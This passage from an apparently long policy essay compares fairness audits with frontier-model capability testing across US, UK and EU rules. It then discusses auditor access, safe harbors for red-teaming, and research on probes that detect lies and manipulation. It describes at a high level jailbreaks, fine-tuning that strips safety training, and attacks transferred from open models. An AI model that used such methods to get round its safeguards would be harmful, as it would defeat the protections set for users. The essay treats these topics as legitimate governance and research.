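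Another part of the order, on civil rights, told federal agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in criminal justice, public benefits, housing, and hiring by government contractors. The order also led to a March 2024 memorandum on the government's own use of AI, which required agencies to test any system that affected people's rights in realistic conditions, look for discrimination and reduce any they found. Agencies that had not done this by December had to stop using the system unless they obtained a waiver or an extension. This was the strictest testing rule to result from the order, and it came from the accountability side, although it did not bind private companies.

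Two days after Biden signed the order, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He had limited it mainly to frontier models. More than 100 organisations and individuals objected in an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. They called the summit a missed opportunity that shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI, and accused Sunak of focusing on speculative risks alongside a few technology firms. Some of their allies did attend, including Raji, a delegate who had led the 2020 work on internal audits.

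Vice President Kamala Harris made the critics' argument in a speech at the US embassy in London on the summit's first day. She described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She also discussed AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and wanted governments to address the full range of risks. The declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at Bletchley mentions fairness and bias, but focuses mostly on possible catastrophes from the most advanced AI systems.

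### Harm on record and harm foreseen

In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched her photograph. Cases like this have a victim, a product and a remedy. That October, after attending the first of a series of closed Senate forums on AI, Raji argued in an essay for *The Atlantic*, *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*, that such cases should come first.

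Russell answered for the other side after a later forum, telling Tech Policy Press that a catastrophe is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because what people do now affects whether it happens. Russell thought people could dismiss the risk only if they already knew how to control such systems, and nobody at the forum had claimed to. A government that waits for documented victims of an engineered pandemic before acting will be too late to prevent it.

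Neither argument refutes the other. A count of past victims is poor evidence about an unprecedented risk, but such a risk doesn't justify neglecting people like Woodruff. The distinction has also blurred since 2023, because Anthropic has had to block scientists suspected of using Claude for biological weapons work. Okezue Bell, president of the youth group Fidutam, had argued at the same forum as Russell that discrimination and disinformation could grow into large-scale risks, so work on them would also help reduce those risks.

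### Testing a model without its setting

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had helped analyse the hazards of OpenAI's code-writing model, objected to the way AI developers used the word "safety". In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf argued for the approach engineers take with aircraft or nuclear plants. They define where and how a system will operate, then work out how it could cause harm there and how much risk is tolerable. A general-purpose model has no defined setting, so nobody can complete these steps for the model alone, and listing its abilities does not amount to a safety assessment.

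Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of this argument, writing that "simply understanding capabilities is not enough" and that regulators must also study the institutions and incentives around a model. They still favored testing the model itself, because a developer may release it to thousands of businesses at once, and thieves may take it before anyone has chosen a use. Khlaaf's method is hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

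Which approach works better depends on what currently prevents the harm. If a would-be attacker lacks only expertise, testing whether the model can supply it is informative. But a benefits agency can wrongly cut off thousands of families with a simple formula that would show no dangerous capabilities on any test.

Fairness audits can also fail to check whether a system works at all. An employer could pass New York's audit with software that picked applicants at random. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told senators in a written statement that bias audits of two leading hiring tools had not examined whether the tools worked.

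### Licences and lawsuits

The case for a licence is that some harms can't be undone. A court can award damages to a rejected job applicant, but it can't recall a stolen model or compensate the victims of a pandemic, and the developer may not have enough money to pay them. Anderljung and colleagues compared a deployment licence to the approval a new drug needs before sale.

Critics were suspicious because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most capable models. In June, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and would still fail to stop the technology from spreading, because training costs keep falling. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen established companies and that regulators with too little expertise may come to depend on the industry. They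 suggested subsidies for smaller developers and waiting periods before regulators could take industry jobs.

The two camps partly agreed on this. The pause letter's signatories wanted liability as well as advance checks, and AI Now wanted firm restrictions rather than lawsuits alone. Liability is also less effective against discrimination than it first appears, because an applicant rejected by software usually can't see how it treated everyone else and may have no evidence for a lawsuit without an audit.

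### Who sees the results

*Gender Shades* worked by publishing the names of companies with bad results. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, Raji argues for legal protection and better access for third-party auditors because they provide "concrete evidence focused on the concerns of an affected population". That population can use the evidence only if they can see it. AI Now warned that a company that reviews research before publication can suppress it by invoking trade secrecy.

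Capability testers have a stronger reason to keep results confidential, since some could help an attacker. Anderljung and colleagues would let testers either publish their results or send them to a regulator. Biden's order required developers to send their results to the government. That keeps dangerous details private, but the public must rely on officials to notice a weak test and act on it. Neither camp had much reason to oppose publishing basic facts about each test, such as who ran it, but the order didn't require this.

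### Who was in the room

The Senate's forums showed how much the choice of guests could shape the debate. About 60 percent of the 22 people at the first, in September 2023, were well-known figures from technology companies, and senators could not ask questions. The fourth covered AI in areas such as hiring, housing and medicine, and its sixteen participants shared two hours. They included Narayanan, Mitchell and Surya Mattu, who co-wrote *Machine Bias*, as well as the chief executive of the face recognition company Clearview AI. At the start of the eighth, on "doomsday scenarios", each of the 17 guests had up to 30 seconds to give a probability of doom.

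*Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat*, a report by civil society groups and academics, calls the forums "opaque" and objects that they replaced public hearings. Some critics went further and suspected companies of promoting talk of catastrophe to win rules that would keep out competitors. At the eighth forum, however, Russell said that the guests who put the probability of doom at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Interests within the industry differed, since a laboratory might gain from licensing while an investor in its smaller rivals would lose.

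The dispute also concerned funding. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and Mitchell said the pause letter advanced "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risk, supported much of the research on frontier regulation, and two of its staff were among the named respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey. The accountability side also had wealthy backers. In the London speech, Harris announced that ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, had committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest.

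A funder's preferences can explain why a question gets studied without making the answer wrong. Testers' dependence on the companies they test is a more serious problem, because those companies can withdraw their cooperation. The AI Now Institute's *Related Press* page quotes its co-executive director, Amba Kak, still making this point in September 2026: "We need a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission".

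### What governments kept

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, building on a taskforce it had set up earlier that year with £100 million. The institute initially planned to evaluate effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities, safeguards and loss of control. Harris announced an American counterpart the same week, within the federal standards agency NIST, and in 2024 the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

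In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was alarmed that the government had explicitly removed bias from the renamed institute's scope. The AI Security Institute still did some social research, and later that year its researchers published experiments with nearly 77,000 people on how well chatbots change political opinions.

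President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new term. Developers no longer had to report their red-teaming results under it, and agencies lost its instructions on civil rights. Other changes followed over the next six months:

- In January, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on AI in hiring, including its explanation of how the four-fifths rule applied to software.
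- In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".
- In April, the White House replaced the memorandum on government AI. Agencies still had to test high-impact systems and assess their effects, but the new version dropped the separate duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination.
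- In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- In July, the administration's AI Action Plan told NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The same plan told CAISI to evaluate frontier models for threats to national security.

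The European Union kept both kinds of requirement in its AI Act, and several American states passed laws of their own.

### Why fairness lost its place

In the United States, politics explains these events better than the idea that capability testing pushed fairness aside, as the critics of 2023 had feared. Both tracks grew under Biden, and fairness had the stricter testing rule until the Trump administration removed it. That administration also attacked the legal basis for disparate impact claims in lending and housing, where frontier testing was not an alternative priority. Capability testing also lost its one mandatory reporting rule on the same day.

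Britain is a harder case because the Labour government that narrowed the institute's remit had no general campaign against equality law. A wish to stay close to Washington may have played a part, since the government made the change three days after joining the United States in declining to sign an international declaration on "inclusive" AI at a summit in Paris. But the institute had grown out of a taskforce for frontier models, and bias was never central to its work. In September 2023, while building up that taskforce, the previous government had disbanded the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had worked on algorithmic bias. It seems likely that work on frontier models displaced some work on bias then, though nobody has shown how much money or staff time moved.

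Capability testing may have made the cuts easier in both countries in another way. Ministers who dropped fairness could still point to a working institute that tested AI, and could defend its work on weapons and hacking to voters who disliked anything resembling a diversity programme. Because fairness work and capability testing were separate, a government could abandon the first and keep the second. Combining them might have protected fairness work, or it might have led both countries to lose their institutes.

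## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains both kinds of test. It classes software for hiring, lending and other sensitive purposes as "high-risk" and makes the seller show that it meets set requirements, much as EU law does for machinery. These rules address many of the harms that algorithm auditors study. Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models because of what the Act calls "systemic risk", and these rules draw on dangerous capability testing.

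### High-risk uses

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes biometrics, education, employment, essential public services, policing and migration. A company that sells a system for one of these uses (the provider) must manage the system's risks, examine its data for bias, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements.

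Providers mostly assess their own systems. Under the text of Article 43 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), biometric systems are the only ones on the list that can need an outside check. A notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products, carries out the check, but a maker of biometric software can avoid it by fully applying official technical standards. The provider of a hiring tool assesses the tool itself, which Hartmann and colleagues would call a first-party audit. The European Commission can extend outside checks to hiring tools without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

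Some organisations that use a high-risk system must also assess its impact on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* gives the official text, which covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone using AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe:

- how they will use it
- how long and how often they will use it
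- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- how it might harm them
- how people will oversee it
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints

They must then send the results to the national regulator. The list does not require them to measure how the system treats each group, so an organisation could complete the assessment without calculating any impact ratios.

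### Models with systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Engineers estimate a model's total by multiplying the number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of word fragments in its training text, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly above the EU threshold. The developer of a model above that threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power as posing systemic risk.

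Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the adversarial tests.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
3. Report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

If a developer's documents don't show whether it has complied, the AI Office can test the model itself, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

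### One hiring tool under both sets of rules

Suppose a small French company builds a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, using an American developer's frontier model. A supermarket chain and a public hospital buy it. Once all the rules apply, each of them has different duties:

| Organisation | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Test the model for systemic risks, report to the AI Office, and tell the toolmaker what the model can and can't do |
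| Toolmaker | Check the data for bias, document the tool, and carry out the conformity assessment |
| Supermarket chain | Have competent staff oversee the tool, and tell applicants about it |
| Public hospital | The same, plus register its use of the tool and assess its effect on fundamental rights |

Suppose the model ranks applicants with foreign names lower. The developer's tests for weapons and cyberattacks would not reveal this. The toolmaker should discover it, but may not be able to find the cause because it can't see everything that went into the model. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's part in the decision, and can complain to the national regulator. If the regulator can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days with whatever information it considers relevant. This is the most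 useful link between the two sets of rules, because New York's auditors had no comparable way to get information from a reluctant vendor.

New York's law has two advantages for outsiders. It requires an auditor from outside the company, and it makes employers publish impact ratios. The EU requires much more work from the toolmaker but lets the toolmaker check that work itself, and it does not require anyone to publish results for each group. Researchers therefore could not assemble a European version of Gerchick and colleagues' dataset from documents that companies must publish.

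### Which risks developers must assess

The Act leaves the details of Article 55 to a code of practice. Developers don't have to sign it, but following it is the simplest way to show that they comply. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others. The nine who led the work on its safety chapter included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and Markus Anderljung, lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

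They had to decide which systemic risks every developer must assess, and large-scale discrimination became the most disputed item:

| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six risks that every developer had to assess |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the compulsory list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list of risks that developers could consider |
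| Final code, July 2025 | An example that developers must draw on when they compile their own list of possible risks |

Digital rights groups, including the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, protested against the March draft. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also told the Commission that lawmakers had never intended to let developers choose whether to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

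Both sides could cite the Act on whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, gives harmful bias and discrimination as an example. But the definition in Article 3 covers only risks "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, which arguably excludes discrimination because much simpler software can also discriminate.

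In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs called this definition the core of the Act's idea of systemic risk, and wrote that the code had involved "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They did not mention discrimination there, but their reading of the law would explain why they removed it from the compulsory list. The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

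The chairs had a reasonable legal case, because a recital can't override an article, but it was not conclusive. Article 3 also mentions harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and a bias in one popular model could spread to thousands of products. An advanced model can also judge a free-text application or conduct an interview, which older software did badly or not at all, so some kinds of discrimination may well be specific to advanced models.

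The final wording is a partial compromise. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, specify four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

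For each of these, the developer must define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. These levels are capability thresholds much like those in the laboratories' own policies, and the developer still chooses where to set them.

Discrimination goes through a longer process. The developer compiles a list of possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy and public mental health. It then analyses each risk and decides which are systemic. A developer could conclude that discrimination isn't specific to advanced models and test no further. In its report to the AI Office, it would have to describe how it identified risks, so the regulator could challenge the decision. The public might never see the reasoning, because the code requires developers to publish summaries only where necessary to assess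 or reduce systemic risk.

Discrimination also appears elsewhere in the code. Harmful manipulation includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics, and "discriminatory bias" is among the tendencies of a model that could give rise to a systemic risk. The rules on serious incidents are firmer. A developer must send the AI Office a first report within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved:

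| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer that never tested for discrimination might therefore still have to report it once it had happened, provided that somebody noticed.

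The drafters also gave up on numerical targets for compliance. Article 56 asks for key performance indicators "as appropriate", but the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and said the final version would have none either. The drafters strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

### Outside evaluators

The other major dispute was whether developers should have to let outsiders test their models before release. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, described mounting industry opposition during the drafting. They compared relying on internal tests to letting companies write and grade their own exams, and pointed out that EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. Because there were few qualified evaluators, they proposed requiring outside assessment unless a developer had searched for an evaluator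 for four weeks without finding one.

The final code largely adopts this idea. A developer must run its own tests and also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, with two exemptions. One applies if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then proceed, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

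The other exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the developer must have no reason to expect new dangers. This should seldom excuse a model that advances the frontier. One weakness is that the developer can use a model no outsider ever tested as the reference, if that model was on the market before July 2025 and the developer has no reason to think it unacceptably risky.

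Evaluators must have expertise in the risk, protect their data and agree to keep trade secrets confidential. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. Depending on the test, access can include the model's internal activations and a version with few or no safeguards. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5.

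After release, developers must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. Developers choose these evaluators using published criteria and promise not to retaliate against them with lawsuits or technical measures such as account bans. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, break the law on personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

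This is a real safe harbor, and it would have helped the NYU researchers whose accounts Facebook closed. But it covers only evaluators with access under the scheme. Someone who tests a model through an ordinary account, as Buolamwini and Gebru tested face analysis software, gets no clear protection. Soder and Oueslati also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. Without accreditation, a developer may be able to choose a lenient evaluator, as employers can in New York.

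Outside testing started in the accountability tradition, but EU law gives it a bigger role in capability testing. A developer that follows the code needs an outsider to examine whether its model could help with a cyberattack, while a company that turns the same model into a hiring tool can assess the tool without one.

### Signatures and enforcement

As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were also missing from the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance in another way.

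The duties began in August 2025. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, explains that the AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market. As of early December 2026, the office did not appear to have announced a fine or a recall under these powers. This is weak evidence of how strict the office will be, since the Commission took about three years after the Digital Services Act became law to issue its first fine under that act. The code's drafters were worried about the office's capacity and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

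### The delay

The high-risk rules were also due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

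The Commission had a fair reason for the delay, since a toolmaker that has to check its own product for bias needs to know what counts as an adequate check. Local Law 144 is an example of what can go wrong when a city requires audits without good standards for the data. But applicants still lose 16 months of protection, and possibly more. A tool already on sale when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so toolmakers have a reason to launch early.

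The amendment kept or strengthened some protections against present harms. From December 2026, it bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, which could help auditors who don't know applicants' ethnicity. But public bodies that protect fundamental rights must now request a company's documents through the national regulator instead of directly from the company. The delay didn't affect the ban on most software that infers workers' emotions, which has applied since February 2025.

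For now, though, the delay leaves the Act much stronger on capability testing than on accountability audits. Between August 2026 and December 2027, the AI Office can penalise the developer of a new frontier model for not testing whether it could help with a biological attack, but no regulator can use the Act's high-risk rules to penalise a company for not checking its hiring tool for bias. Older equality and data protection laws still apply, but a rejected applicant who sues under them won't have the records that the Act would have made the toolmaker keep.

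The delay to the high-risk rules also weakens the case for taking discrimination off the code's compulsory list. Leaving discrimination to those rules was easier to defend in July 2025, when they were only a year away. The Commission could reduce the gap by pressing developers to explain, in their reports to the AI Office, why they decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk.

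## How much access auditors of frontier models get and need

The EU's code of practice requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate access to a model, but how much is adequate depends on what the evaluators are testing for. Outside that scheme, developers mostly decide how much access to give. An auditor usually needs an account, which the developer can close. Much of the other evidence, such as the training data, the results of internal tests and the records of what the model did, exists only inside the company.

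### What the terms forbid

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that chatbot developers have even more control over researchers than social networks do. Many posts on a social network are public, whereas only the user who asked sees a chatbot's answer. In early 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited users from getting around a model's safeguards. This rule is sensible for most customers, but red-teamers test safeguards by trying to get around them.

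Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney. Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, had reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if someone's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Replacing accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and a developer may also block the researcher's credit card and email address.

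According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers responded by choosing tamer subjects or sharing their findings only with close contacts. Others preferred to test Meta's Llama models, which they could download and run without an account. It's hard to tell how much research the terms have prevented. The evidence comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, which leave out anyone who gave up before starting, and Longpre and colleagues say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger told a workshop that real examples of abandoned research would help win legal protection for security research. Geiger is from the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for such protection.

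Several developers had already promised not to sue people who reported security flaws. But these promises mostly covered conventional flaws, such as a way into another user's account, and left out bias, hate speech and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper.

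### Two kinds of safe harbor

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, the company would not sue a researcher who tests its models in good faith, and would waive any terms that forbid the test. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also try not to suspend the researcher's account, and would restore any account it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days, and avoid harming users or looking at their data.

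A criminal could claim to be a researcher. This is manageable for the legal commitment, because a court can judge afterwards whether the person followed the rules. Account bans are more difficult, because the company has to decide while the suspicious prompts are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits vet researchers and give them access keys that the developer can trace. The institution would then be responsible for any misuse. A company that prefers to keep control of access could instead let researchers appeal bans, ideally to an independent reviewer.

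Neither commitment would protect a researcher from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images even to test a safeguard, and only a government can make an exception.

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre also led, adds a system for reporting what researchers find. It proposes a standard form for describing a flaw, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass each report to every company it affects. The last part is needed because, as Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind had explained at the Stanford workshop, a flaw in one developer's model can also affect every product built on it, and there was no agreed rule about whom to tell.

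By September 2026, the signatories of the EU code's safety chapter, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, had promised some protection to evaluators who receive access under the code. Longpre and colleagues wanted a broader promise that would protect researchers based on their conduct, even if the company had not chosen them.

### The copyright exemption

American researchers also worried about Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covered good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, a petitioner asked for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics wanted it to include other harmful outputs. A section of the Justice Department and Senator Mark Warner wrote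 in support of the research. Trade groups objected that the exemption was too broad, and two warned that it could apply to Blu-ray players with AI features.

In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusing the exemption, though it acknowledged that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. The Office found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies that run AI models on their own servers and control who may use them. An exemption would not stop those companies from closing accounts. The Office also thought the research was unlikely to fall under Section 1201. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the recommendation in full.

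The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* reports that the Hacking Policy Council welcomed the reasoning behind the refusal, which it took as confirmation that techniques for testing AI do not violate Section 1201. That is a fair reading, although an official opinion that a law is unlikely to apply gives researchers less certainty than an exemption would. The decision also did not remove the main obstacle, the terms of service. The Copyright Office suggested that Congress might want to act.

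### The case for looking inside

A researcher whose account is safe can still see only what goes into the model and what comes out. Casper and colleagues argue that this black-box access is too little for a rigorous audit. Nobody can try every possible input, so a tester who finds no failures may have missed them. With white-box access, a tester can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running this kind of search on an openly available model. The inputs they found also worked on the commercial models.

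When a black-box tester gets a refusal, they may not be able to tell whether it came from the model or from the developer's filter. The difference matters if the weights might leak, because a thief could run the model without the filter. A thief could also train the model further. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. To find out what abilities remain despite safety training, an auditor has to be allowed to train the model in the same way.

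Internal access can also provide better evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users' political views. Comparing its answers to liberals and conservatives might reveal flattery, but finding none in a few hundred conversations would prove little. An auditor who can see the model's activations can test whether a classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If none can, the model is much less likely to be adapting its answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that methods for interpreting activations were still imperfect.

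Some evidence is outside the model. An auditor who knows which tests the developer has run can focus on the gaps, and one who can search the training data may find the source of a problem. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a case for black-box access, the simpler kind, because black-box tests show how a system behaves, work on any type of model and carry fewer risks for the developer. The paper leaves open which audits need more access.

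### What developers stand to lose

A competitor that learned how a company trained its model could copy the method, and a thief who obtained the weights could use the model for anything. Training data and chat logs can contain personal information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even ordinary access has some of these risks. Outsiders have used it to work out characteristics of a model, extract text from its training data and train imitations.

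While lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. The claim is plausible for ordinary performance, which users experience as outputs, but much less plausible for abilities that safety training has hidden.

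Casper and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the risks:

- Auditors could run their tools on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights.
- They could design a test on a mock model, then submit it for the developer to run on the real one.
- They could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites.
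- Contracts and laws could punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing.

These measures guard against theft better than they protect trade secrets, because an auditor who has learned a training method can't forget it. But neither can employees, whom rival laboratories regularly try to recruit, and Casper and colleagues suspect that employees are the greater risk. The remote option also needs careful design, since some internal signals could let a user reconstruct the weights.

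Another, less respectable reason for developers to refuse auditors more access is that it may reveal poor risk management, which could damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Security measures won't remove that worry, and an audit that couldn't reveal poor risk management would be useless.

### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, tested whether an auditor with limited access could make up for it with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. Each probe had a set size, number of queries and level of access to the model under audit. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how well each probe did.

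They repeated this for every combination on a grid and drew lines connecting those that gave equally good audits. If a line slopes, the auditor can trade one resource for the other. If it runs parallel to the data axis, for example, more data doesn't improve the audit.

The lowest level of access was the model's final answer. The next added a numerical score, such as the model's confidence in that answer. Higher levels added the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of the model's calculation, starting with the layer nearest the output. "Compute" meant the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

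| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's task | Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | Detect when a developer substitutes the model's response to a different input | Detect when a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
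| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure | Mean absolute error | AUROC | AUROC |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimated gap and the true one, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

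**Fairness.** Each classifier made a yes-or-no decision about an invented case described by five numbers, one of which gave the person's group. Goyal and colleagues rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training, so the models varied widely in how unequally they treated the groups. They trained the probes on 1,155 of these models and ran the final test on 253 others. Making the probe larger cut its error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

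The definition of the gap explains most of this:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Both averages come from the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs. Suppose a classifier gives a positive result for half of each group. If the auditor runs it on two people from each group and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/2 + 0.25/2) = 0.5, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. With 50 people from each group, it falls to √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1.

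In **manipulation**, a dishonest developer hides the model's real response to a query by reporting its response to a similar case, on which the model reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence. A probe that saw only the final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. On average, the confidence score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

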